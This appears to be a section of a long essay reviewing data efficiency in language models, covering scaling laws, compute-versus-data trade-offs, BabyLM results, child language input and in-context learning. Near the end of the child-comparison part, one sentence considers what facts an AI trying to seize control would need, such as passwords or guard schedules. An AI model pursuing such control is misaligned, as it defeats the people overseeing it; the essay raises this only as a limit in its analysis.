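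Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and text should grow at the same rate, which in practice meant about 20 tokens per weight. To test this they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their formula for the error is

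L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average penalty per token on text the model has not seen. This is the same penalty as before, but with natural logarithms, so one unit equals about 1.44 bits. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their training runs.

- **E** is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. Nobody can predict every next word, so some loss is unavoidable. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69.
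- **A/N^α** is the extra loss from the model's limited size. It shrinks towards zero as the model grows.
- **B/D^β** is the extra loss from the limited amount of text, and it shrinks towards zero as the text grows.

The exponents α and β set how quickly the two extra losses shrink. Hoffmann's β is 0.2849, so each halving of the loss from limited text takes 2^(1/0.2849), or about 11, times as much text. Token counts reach the trillions mainly because this loss falls so slowly with more text.

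The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data for 240 of the training runs from a chart in Hoffmann's paper and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding in the paper had added to the error. Their refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, halving the part of the loss caused by limited text takes nearly seven times as much text.

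The formula also shows why developers don't try to save text. According to the refit, a model with 280 billion weights could match Chinchilla's loss with about 540 billion tokens, which is 2.6 times fewer. But training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so the larger model would need about 55 percent more, and it would cost more to run afterwards. When text is plentiful, a smaller model trained on more text is the better choice. Hoffmann's result therefore reduced the computation needed to reach a given loss but increased the amount of text needed.

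### A model of infinite size

Patel argued that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by only about a factor of ten. He was responding to people who think that models 10 to 100 times larger might match human sample efficiency. They reason that larger models need less text, and that the human brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, while the leading models have about 5 trillion weights by Patel's estimate.

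The calculation starts from a compute-optimal model, which has the lowest loss possible for its training budget.

1. At the best split of the budget, making the model 1 percent larger lowers the loss as much as adding 1 percent more text. In symbols, αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
2. The loss from limited size is therefore β/α times the loss from limited text, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
3. If the model becomes infinitely large, the loss from limited size disappears. The loss from limited text can then rise to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β without making the model worse overall.
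4. Let D′ be the amount of text at which this happens, so that B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Solving for the saving gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The saving is 8.5-fold with Hoffmann's exponents and 7.1-fold with the refit. Most of it comes from the first increases in model size. A twentyfold increase over the compute-optimal size, from 5 trillion weights to 100 trillion, would already give a saving of about 4.5-fold.

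E, A and B have dropped out, so the saving depends only on the two exponents. Patel wrote that other constants would not change the nature of the result. Some values would, since setting α and β both to 0.1 would make the saving 2¹⁰, or 1,024-fold, but none of the fits by other researchers comes near that.

Patel's argument also assumed that size and data contribute to the loss independently. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, showed that they do not. The simple sum makes its largest errors where size and text are far out of proportion, and an infinitely large model is the extreme case. They proposed a coupled formula:

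L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

The extra exponent k applies to both models being compared, so it cancels, and the saving is still (1 + β/α)^(1/β). Only the fitted values of α and β change. Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas to Farseer, an existing collection of training runs, and to their own runs. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) gives another set of exponents from models with up to 600 million weights.

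| Fit | α | β | Saving at infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1-fold |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5-fold |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs, simple sum | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14-fold |
| The same runs, coupled formula | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7-fold |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs, simple sum | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1-fold |
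| The same runs, coupled formula | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7-fold |

In both collections, the coupled formula predicted held-out runs more accurately and gave the smaller saving. So Patel had a detail of the scaling law wrong, but correcting it helps his argument.

A more serious gap in the argument is that it starts from a model trained on the compute-optimal amount of text. Many developers train a smaller model on far more text than that, because a small model is cheaper to run. Size limits such a model more than text does, so enlarging it could save more text. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. With the constants from the refit and 33 trillion tokens, an infinitely large model would need about 8 times less text if all the weights count, and about 77 times less if only the active ones do. It is unclear from the formula which count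 is right, because Hoffmann's models used all their weights for every token.

All these savings are extrapolated from models with at most a few tens of billions of weights to one of infinite size. They apply to one family of architectures, trained in a single pass over fresh text. A different kind of learner could have quite different exponents, and Patel concluded that humans must be on a different scaling curve.

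### Unlimited computing on a small corpus

A huge model trained on a small corpus tends to overfit: it memorises details of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how much better a model could do with a fixed corpus and unlimited computing. They chose this question because the supply of web text grows by about 3 percent each year, while the computing that developers use for pretraining grows fourfold each year.

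The experiment is also relevant to the idea behind *That Alien Message*, that a mind can make up for missing observations by thinking harder. It limits the learner's observations to 200 million tokens of web text but sets no limit on computation.

The researchers first tried the usual remedies for a shortage of text, training on it several times and using a larger model. Both helped at first and then made the results worse. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss was about 3.75.

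The researchers then increased the weight decay, a form of regularisation (the general name for methods that prevent overfitting). Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, which makes memorising harder. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, the loss kept falling as the models grew, and the researchers estimated that it would level off at 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

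They did better still with ensembles, in which several models train separately on the same text, each from a different random start, and their predictions are averaged. An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that each model picks up different patterns in the text. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size was 3.17.

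To express this as a saving in data, Kim and colleagues also trained models in the usual way on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. From the resulting curve they estimated that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. With regularisation and larger models but no ensembles, the saving was 2.29 times. Both figures rely on extrapolation to infinity, but an ensemble they actually trained, made up of five models with 1.4 billion weights each, gave 3.75 times. The best ensemble also scored about 9 percent higher on three standard question sets than the best model without the extra regularisation.

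The researchers had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a small new model, with 300 million weights, on that text and the original corpus. The new model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage. In another experiment, a model trained on the original corpus and text from just one other model of the same size matched the estimated limit for an infinitely large model. Neither experiment added new observations, so the improvement came from computation alone.

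This gives the sparse-data premise some support, since computing substituted for data. But unlimited computing helped only about as much as having five times as much text would. The experiment tested known methods, so it cannot rule out that an ideal learner could get far more out of the same 200 million tokens.

Kim and colleagues reported a larger saving in data, 17.5-fold, when they gave an already trained model further training in mathematics. They trained Meta's Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights on 4 billion tokens from a mathematical corpus of 73 billion. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for a single model trained by the original method on all 73 billion tokens.

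That is a gain in marginal efficiency, because the count leaves out the trillions of tokens Llama had already trained on. The comparison is also weak, because the run on 73 billion tokens kept the original settings. With those settings, the average for 4 billion tokens was 30.6 percent. Updating the weights after smaller batches of text raised it to 34.5 percent, repeating the text raised it to 35.8 percent, and the ensemble accounted for the remaining gain. Better settings might have improved the run on 73 billion tokens too, which would make the saving smaller.

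Earlier studies reported that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words, get more out of limited text than ordinary models do. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this advantage was mostly due to too little regularisation in the ordinary model. On 100 million tokens with the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the diffusion model's loss fell to 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42.

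Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on both the full text and copies with some words hidden. Even on top of the strong weight decay, this still helped a little, about as much as having 1.3 times as much data.

### Repeated and rewritten text at larger scale

These experiments used far less text than commercial models do. The largest corpus in Kim and colleagues' main experiment was 1.6 billion tokens, about 1/20,000 the size of DeepSeek's. Their fitted curves for the old and new methods fall at nearly the same rate, so they expect the fivefold saving to persist with more text, though they warn that the fits are noisy.

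Qin and colleagues give some reason for doubt. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million weights, adding to the training data either repetitions of the same text or paraphrases written by another model. They replace D in the scaling law with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of added tokens and η is the ratio of an added token's value to a fresh one's.

As the added text increases, its total value levels off. The corpus can never be worth more than 1 + R\* times its original size, where

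R\* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

K, ρ and σ are fitted constants. Both exponents are negative, so the ceiling falls as the model grows and as the number of tokens per weight rises. For a model with 600 million weights and 20 tokens per weight, the constants for repetition give an R\* of about 4, so repeating the corpus without limit helps at most as much as having five times as much distinct text. For a model with 70 billion weights and the same ratio, the limit is about 1.6 times.

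That second number is an extrapolation to a model more than a hundred times larger than any in the study. Qin and colleagues also did not test ensembles. The ceiling is higher when a model has very little text for its size, the case that matters most for the premise. So their result casts more doubt on large savings at commercial scale than on savings from a small corpus.

Another problem with paraphrasing is that the model that writes the paraphrases needs training data too. Qin and colleagues cite studies in which rewritten web text made training three to ten times faster, but the paraphrases in their own experiments came from SmolLM2, a small model trained on about 11 trillion tokens. Those tokens count towards from-scratch efficiency, so by that measure the method saves no data.

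Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Zitong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids most of this difficulty. It finds pairs of similar documents in the corpus, trains a model to write one document of each pair from the other, and then uses that model to write new documents. That model is trained on the same corpus as the final model, although the search for similar documents uses an outside model. In tests with up to a trillion training tokens, the method produced up to about 60 percent of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much fresh text would have brought.

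### Better methods or better data

Patel doubted that sample efficiency in training had improved much in recent years. He thought developers had mainly widened and improved the data, partly by having hundreds of experts write examples for each new skill. He saw reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the attempts that succeed, as another way to produce data, because it uses computing power to find good examples for the model to learn from.

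Patel also argued that if training methods drove progress, lagging developers would find it harder to keep up. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate he cited. Anyone can collect a rival model's answers and train on them, but the rival's training methods are harder to copy.

Methods also spread, which weakens this argument. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's weights. According to the paper *Kimi K2*, Muon helps a model learn more from each token. Moonshot published the details, and DeepSeek then trained its V4 models with Muon.

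The best evidence against Patel's doubt is a comparison of two models trained on the same corpus. *EMO* (2026) describes a model trained on 1 trillion tokens from the corpus of an older open model, OLMoE, plus a final phase of 50 billion tokens. It consistently outperformed OLMoE, which was trained on 5 trillion tokens. Better text cannot explain this fivefold reduction in tokens. Some of the gain may come from size, because the newer model has 14 billion weights in total and OLMoE has about 7 billion, though both use roughly 1 billion for each token. The rest must come from changes to the design and training.

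Many announcements of progress are about computing rather than data. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports about 2.5 times better "overall scaling efficiency" than Kimi K2 and attributes it to changes in architecture, training and data together. That figure does not measure how many tokens the new model needs to reach a given loss. A developer with a more efficient method can also use the computing it saves to train on more text.

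Patel seems to describe developers' past practice correctly but to underestimate what they could do. Some methods let models learn more from each token, and some commercial models use them. But text has been plentiful, so developers have used these methods to build better models rather than to train on less text. That may change as computing power grows faster than the supply of text.

The known savings are still small compared with the gap between models and people. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, and DeepSeek's 33 trillion is 165,000 times as much. If infinite model size reduces the data needed by a factor of 8.5, the methods of Kim and colleagues by another 5.17, and hiding words by another 1.3, the combined saving is about 57-fold, which leaves a gap of nearly 3,000-fold. With the 77-fold saving for infinite size, the gap is still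 about 300-fold. Both calculations overstate the combined saving, because the work by Kim and colleagues already includes much of the benefit of size.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues allows a more direct check, since its 200 million tokens happen to match Patel's figure for a person. Even with unlimited computing, the estimated loss was 3.17, which corresponds to a typical probability of 4 percent for the token that actually comes next. With unlimited text, their curves level off at a loss of about 1.9, or a probability of about 15 percent. At the rate those curves fall, closing nine tenths of the difference in loss would take 3 to 4.5 trillion tokens.

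## A child's language input compared with a model's

People are the only general learners known to manage with modest amounts of data, so they are the best evidence that a machine could need far less than today's language models do. The strength of that evidence depends on how much data a person gets and why that amount is enough.

### Words heard by ages 5, 12 and 20

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the Stanford psychologist Frank (2023) put a soft upper limit of about a million words a month on the language a child hears. In places where adults don't talk to children much, a child may hear only 100,000 a month. Frank projected both rates to ages 5 and 20, and raised the upper figure to 400 million words for a 20-year-old who also reads two or three books a week. The table adds age 12 at the same monthly rates and compares each figure with the roughly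 25 trillion words that DeepSeek used for its larger V4 model.

| Age | Words, lower bound | Words, upper bound | Model's words for each word the person took in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 million | 60 million | 420,000 to 4.2 million |
| 12 | 14.4 million | 144 million | 170,000 to 1.7 million |
| 20 | 30 million | 400 million | 60,000 to 830,000 |

Other estimates fall in the same range. The LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites recordings of young children that suggest they hear a few million words a year, or tens of millions by age 12. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition in training models on little text, uses a rounded-up figure of 100 million by age 13. Patel calculated his 200 million by adulthood from a rate of about 2,000 words an hour.

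These ratios exaggerate how wasteful the models are, because a model learns much more than a child does. DeepSeek's training text covers programming, law and medicine, which few 12-year-olds know much about. A fairer comparison would be to train a model on as many words as a child encounters and test what it has learned.

### Models trained on a child's amount of text

The BabyLM Challenge has made that comparison every year since 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words or, in a harder category, 10 million. At first they could repeat the text as often as they liked. The organisers now also limit the total a model reads, including repeats, to a billion words, or 100 million in the harder category (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). That allows ten passes through a corpus of the maximum size.

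The best-known test of a model's grammar, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing scores 50 percent, and individual people score close to 90. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) ranks GPT-BERT, which won the BabyLM Challenge in 2024, as the best small model. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. It scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million.

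GPT-2, an older OpenAI design that only predicts the next word, scored 75 percent with 100 million words. GPT-BERT did better with a tenth of the text. Its design may not fully explain the improvement, since a third of its training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection that a much larger language model wrote. But a score of 86 percent shows that a network with no built-in grammar can learn most of the basic rules of English from roughly as much language as a child hears.

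Progress since then has been slow. Entrants submitted 32 models in 2025. Among models trained on 100 million words, a diffusion model won on the language tasks with an average of 58.4, but the organisers' own version of GPT-BERT reached 63.0. The winner with 10 million words, which was trained to concentrate on the hidden words it predicted least well, beat GPT-BERT by one point. Many teams tried curriculum learning, which usually means presenting easy text before hard text, but ordering the text by hand has not helped consistently.

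BabyLM (2026) added a category for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. Among that year's English entries limited to 100 million words, the best BLiMP score was 80.75 percent when *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) appeared. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that its entry achieved the best score on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world, with 59.54 percent. Guessing would score about 50 percent.

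Besides lacking world knowledge, models trained on little data have trouble with rarer grammar. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. A learner that moved the first one would produce "is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children master this, but Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on up to 50 million words scored barely above chance on such questions, and that more text did not help. Charpentier and colleagues describe a study in which models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer.

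The models' most important failure, for the sparse-data premise, is in learning new tasks. The organisers wanted to test the models with prompts alone but could not, because robust in-context learning does not develop with so little text. They cite research in which the internal mechanisms for it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. By contrast, a five-year-old who has heard 60 million words can learn a game from an explanation.

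Bazin and colleagues doubt that these models learn as children do. A model that makes ten passes through 100 million words processes a billion words, while a child hears most sentences once. The type of text also seems to matter little. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the text was transcripts of conversations with children or Wikipedia.

### A camera on a child's head

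Children hear words while looking at things. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested how much a network could learn from that pairing. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between 6 and 25 months of age, which covers about 1 percent of the child's waking life in that period. The video yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The network learned to produce similar internal codes for a frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different codes for frames and words that did not go together.

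The researchers then gave the network a word and four frames from the child's recordings, and it had to choose the frame that matched. Across 22 categories it was right 61.6 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 66.7 percent. When the researchers shuffled which utterances went with which frames before training, the network's score fell to 26.7 percent, so it had learned from words and sights that occurred together.

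The small network did much worse on photographs of single objects against a white background, scoring 34.7 percent to CLIP's 99.4. It had learned what a ball or a car looked like in one child's surroundings, and little of that carried over to unfamiliar pictures. It also confused "hand" with sand, because adults mostly said "hand" while the child was playing in sand.

Later work has tested how far the result extends. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, used about 500 hours of recordings from three children, and separate networks learned words from each child's data. The 2024 network went through its recordings many times, but *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports word learning from a single pass in chronological order. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026),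 in *Objects Before Words*, gave the network a built-in tendency to follow whole objects through the video, which raised accuracy on a 15-category version of the test by 2.6 points.

Models did much worse on a harder test. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two standard kinds of vision-and-language model on BabyView, 863 hours of video from children's head cameras. Their test has about 3,700 items covering common and rare words and eight kinds of grammatical construction. Both kinds of model scored near chance. When the researchers trained the same designs on a similar number of captioned images, the models came close to CLIP's performance.

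The amount of data was therefore not the main obstacle. Lin and colleagues measured how well words match pictures by comparing true pairs with shuffled ones. A score of 0 means shuffling makes no difference. Captioned images scored 0.916 and the children's recordings scored 0.012. Adults rarely describe what is in front of a child at that moment, yet children learn to talk.

The same recordings are enough to train a network to see. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on pairs of BabyView frames less than half a second apart. The network was given all of the first frame and a tenth of the second frame, and was trained to predict the rest. Doing this well required inferring what was moving and how. The researchers could then find an object's outline by shifting one small patch of it and checking which other patches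 the network predicted would move.

With no labelled examples, the network identified which of two points was farther away with more than 90 percent accuracy. It also came close to specialised systems at tracking motion, and predicted almost perfectly what happens when a hand pushes or lifts something. Most of this ability remained when the researchers trained it on only 132 hours from one child, even in a single pass ordered by the child's age. V-JEPA2, a well-known video model, did much worse on the physical predictions when trained on the same recordings.

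This is the strongest evidence so far that a different design can learn much more from a child's data. But it covers only vision over fractions of a second, and the network learned no words. People also supplied part of the answer, as they did with the equation finders. The researchers chose to hide unequal shares of the two frames, and performance dropped substantially when they hid equal shares. They also wrote the procedures that turn the network's predictions into depths and outlines.

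### Do the senses make up the difference?

If everything a child sees counts as data, the child may receive more of it than a language model. The LessWrong essay estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information per second. That comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits in the 200 million seconds a child is awake by age 12. Forty trillion tokens of text, at about 4 bits each, contain 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, or one fifteenth as much.

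Patel put a person's sensory input up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At 4 bits per token, the essay's figure for vision alone is 600 trillion tokens, thousands of times more. The estimates differ so much because nobody knows how much of the signal from the eyes to count. Each glance around a bedroom mostly repeats the one before, like the frames of the falling apple.

Patel and Steven Byrnes, replying to the essay, both pointed to people who have never had most of this input. People born blind are as intelligent as anyone else, and Byrnes said the same of deafblind people. He recalled, without checking, that vision provides more than 99 percent of the data reaching the brain. If so, a blind 12-year-old has received less than 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, about a seventh of the amount in the text. Patel added that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than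 200 million tokens of language and still become fully capable adults.

Neither of them cited a study, and the 99 percent matters to the calculation. The essay's author guessed that the other senses together might carry about as much information as vision, which would leave a blind child with half the total. Blind children also handle objects, move around and talk with people who respond to them. Their case is good evidence against the idea that people are intelligent because of how much they see, but weaker evidence against the idea that some direct experience of things makes words easier to learn. A child who already knows a cup by touch only has to attach a name to it, while a model trained on text has to work out what a cup is from the words used around "cup".

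### What evolution could have supplied

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, while a language model starts with random weights. Frank listed this difference among the possible explanations, since some psychologists believe that infants are born with basic knowledge of objects and other people. In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky similarly argued that the sentences a child hears are consistent with endless possible grammars, so something innate must rule most of them out. The failures of small models on questions fit his view, but Bazin and colleagues warned that they do not prove it, because a better learner without innate grammar might succeed.

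Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold a trained brain. He gave its size as 3 gigabytes, but the correct figure is about 750 megabytes, because the genome has about 3 billion base pairs and each is one of four letters, which takes two bits. The smaller figure strengthens his argument. A brain has around 100 trillion synapses, so even if the whole genome described only synapses, it would have about one bit for every 17,000 of them. The genome cannot hold anything like the weights of a leading language model, which take up terabytes.

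A useful prior can be very small, however. Raising a hypothesis from a probability of 2⁻⁸¹⁹² to 2⁻²⁰ takes about 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. The genome is too small to hold an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge, but it has ample room for many such hints, which could add up to a strong bias towards the kind of world people live in. It also has room for a learning procedure and drives such as curiosity and hunger. Patel himself thinks evolution probably found good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning itself happens within a lifetime.

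Patel also objected that models learn additional skills inefficiently. If pretraining does for a model what evolution does for a child, a trained model should learn new skills as efficiently as an educated adult does. An adult doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, yet AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for a single skill. The LessWrong essay counters that a leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. Both can be true, because a model may learn to use a tool for one session but still need thousands of examples to use it reliably.

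### Learning from other people

Children also choose much of what they learn. They point, ask questions and get answers suited to what they have just failed to understand, while a model in pretraining is given whatever text comes next. Training a network on recordings of a child's experience cannot test this explanation properly, because the network receives the results of the child's choices but makes none of its own.

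BabyLM tested a form of interaction in 2025 by letting a larger model act as a teacher. In the organisers' example, a student with the GPT-2 design wrote continuations of passages, and the teacher, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, corrected them. The student scored 37.3 overall, compared with 36.2 for GPT-2 without a teacher. The winning entry, in which the teacher graded stories for coherence, readability and creativity, scored 37.6. GPT-BERT scored 43.5 after training on text alone. Interaction in this form brought only a small gain and relied on a teacher trained on trillions of words.

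The evidence from children is mixed too. Bazin and colleagues cite research on the Tsimane, a people in the Bolivian Amazon, whose children learn the language even though adults rarely speak directly to them when they are young. Studies of children learning English, however, suggest that speech addressed to a child helps a good deal and overheard speech helps little. Being able to ask questions may matter more for learning a craft or a science than for learning to talk, but none of the experiments discussed here measured that.

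### Brain size and the learning algorithm

The LessWrong essay also points to the size of the brain, comparing its 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion weights for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Nobody knows how many weights are equivalent to one synapse, but by most fits of the scaling law, even an infinitely large model would reduce the text needed by less than a factor of ten. So size can explain only a small part of a gap of 100,000-fold or more.

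Byrnes accepts that the story about size "hangs together" but thinks it is wrong. He believes the brain runs a different and much better learning algorithm, which keeps learning throughout life and plans using a model of the world. He has guessed that a human-level AI could be trained from scratch on a single gaming graphics card. The essay's author agrees that today's language models do not plan with a learned world model, but expects such methods to save data by using more computation, for instance to replay old experiences and imagine new ones. The author therefore expects training to need at least a thousand times more computation than Byrnes's guess allows.

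Byrnes also had a good reply to the suggestion that replaying memories explains the human advantage. People pay little attention to anything else while going over a memory, so replay takes time away from new experience. A network can train on its whole corpus ten times, but a child doesn't have time to go over all of their experience that often.

The experiments support Byrnes's narrower claim that the algorithm matters. GPT-BERT outperformed GPT-2 after training on a tenth as many words, and Aw and colleagues' network learned things from children's video that V-JEPA2 did not. Neither result comes near a 100,000-fold difference, and neither is evidence about how much computing a human-level learner would need. A better algorithm and evolution are also not really competing explanations, because if the brain has such an algorithm, evolution found it, and the instructions for building it fit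 into 750 megabytes.

### Years of experience and three webcam frames

Whatever the explanation, human brains become generally capable after a few tens of millions of words, so such a learner is physically possible. This makes one part of the sparse-data premise more believable. Today's models are nowhere near the limit of from-scratch efficiency, and there is no reason to think the brain is at that limit either. A developer who found the brain's method could train a capable system on a tiny fraction of the text used today.

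But a child still gets a great deal of data. At 10 waking hours a day, a five-year-old has had about 66 million seconds of experience, while three webcam frames cover about a tenth of a second. During that time, the child has also touched things, dropped them and heard other people name them. The child also has inherited biases that suit this particular world.

A child learns from 420,000 times less data than DeepSeek's model. A machine that improved on the child by the same factor would have about two and a half minutes of experience and 140 words to learn from. No machine could learn English from that, however intelligent it was, because a typical two-year-old understands about 300 words and most of them would be missing from the 140. Nothing about a dog makes "dog" the right word for it, so a learner has to hear the word from somebody. A system trying to seize control would need many facts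 of the same kind, such as passwords, the layout of a building or who is on duty at night. It could infer some of them from other clues, but it would have to observe or be told the rest.

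## Learning a task from a few examples in the prompt

A pretrained language model can use its prompt to learn facts that nobody could guess, such as the words of an unfamiliar language. This in-context learning is the closest thing in existing systems to the quick inference imagined in *That Alien Message*.

In-context learning became widely known through GPT-3 in 2020. Until then, developers who wanted a language model to do a new task usually trained it further on thousands of examples. GPT-3 could often do a new task after being given only a few examples in the prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished line "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", even though the prompt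 contains no instruction to give a nationality and "a physicist" would also have been true.

GPT-3 could process about 2,000 tokens at a time. By 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could process a million, enough to fit a whole textbook in the prompt.

### What changes inside the model

The model's weights stay fixed, but its activations, the temporary numbers it calculates as it processes the prompt, change. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and revises the lists layer by layer. In each layer, a step called attention compares the tokens and copies information between them, so the numbers for "Marie Curie was" come to reflect the lines about Einstein and Gandhi. If a new prompt leaves out those lines, they no longer affect the model's output.

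Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the process in a tiny transformer with two layers. They trained it on sequences of ten symbols. Within a sequence, each symbol depended on the one before it according to fixed probabilities, but those probabilities differed between sequences. To predict what comes after a B, the trained network works as follows:

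1. The first layer gives every position a record of the symbol just before it.
2. The second layer searches those records for positions that came right after an earlier B.
3. It averages the symbols it finds there, which shows how often each symbol has followed B in this sequence.
4. The network predicts the next symbol from those frequencies.

The network needed long training to learn the counting procedure and store it in its weights, but it gets the counts from a single input sequence and holds them in its activations.

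### Examples as evidence about the task

Xie and colleagues interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference. Most documents keep to one subject and format, so a model that predicts text well has to infer what kind of document it is reading. Biographies, for instance, often give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. The model can use the same skill on a prompt full of examples. In this reading, as in Li and Teng's idealised version, pretraining supplies a prior over tasks and the examples update it:

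P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The sum runs over all the tasks the model has learned.

Suppose each example is four times as probable under the right task as under the alternatives. The odds in favour of the right task then grow fourfold with every example. How many examples the model needs to be 99 percent sure depends on where it started:

| Starting probability of the right task | Examples needed |
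|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 24 |
| 1 in a million | 14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 |
| 1 in 10 | 5 |
| 1 in 2 | 4 |

A good prior cuts the number of examples needed from 24 to 4 or 5. A poor prior takes only a few more examples to overcome, since making the right task a thousand times less probable adds about five. But if the right task starts with zero probability, no number of examples will help.

Xie and colleagues proved that, for an idealised kind of text, a perfectly trained model's predictions become optimal as the examples accumulate. This holds even though the prompts differ from ordinary text, which rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof assumes that the right task is already among those that generated the pretraining text. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not establish that models treat every ordinary prompt this way.

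Tests show that real models follow Bayes' rule only roughly at best. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared the probabilities that language models gave with the exact Bayesian answers. The tests used the game Twenty Questions and an invented science called ProteinWorld, in which a model classifies fictional proteins from experimental results. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models generally broke Bayes' rule. Recent models that reasoned first could calculate exact answers and stay consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they closely approximated answers that have no exact formula.

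That supports the sparse-data premise as far as updating goes. However, ProteinWorld gives the model a fixed list of protein classes and a starting probability for each. The equation finders had a similar advantage because people chose the variables for them. A system in a truly unfamiliar situation has to come up with the possibilities itself.

### How many tasks a model must practise first

If in-context learning only selected among tasks from pretraining, it would be useless for a new one. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a transformer can learn in context a task that was not in its pretraining.

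Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. Each example had eight random inputs and one output, which was the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its hidden number, plus some noise. The transformer saw up to 16 examples of a task and predicted each output from the examples before it. The researchers varied the number of different tasks in pretraining and compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The first, a memorising predictor, is limited to the hidden lists used in pretraining. The second, a standard statistical method called ridge regression, allows any list but favours small numbers, and is the best approach to new tasks of this kind.

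With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the network behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it behaved more like ridge regression. The effect of longer training changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, training longer on the same tasks made the network behave more like the memorising predictor again, while above it, longer training improved the network on tasks it had never seen, until it was about as good at them as ridge regression.

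This suggests that models may be able to handle tasks they weren't trained on. The number of tasks needed only roughly doubled when the hidden list doubled in length, even though the number of possible lists grows exponentially with length.

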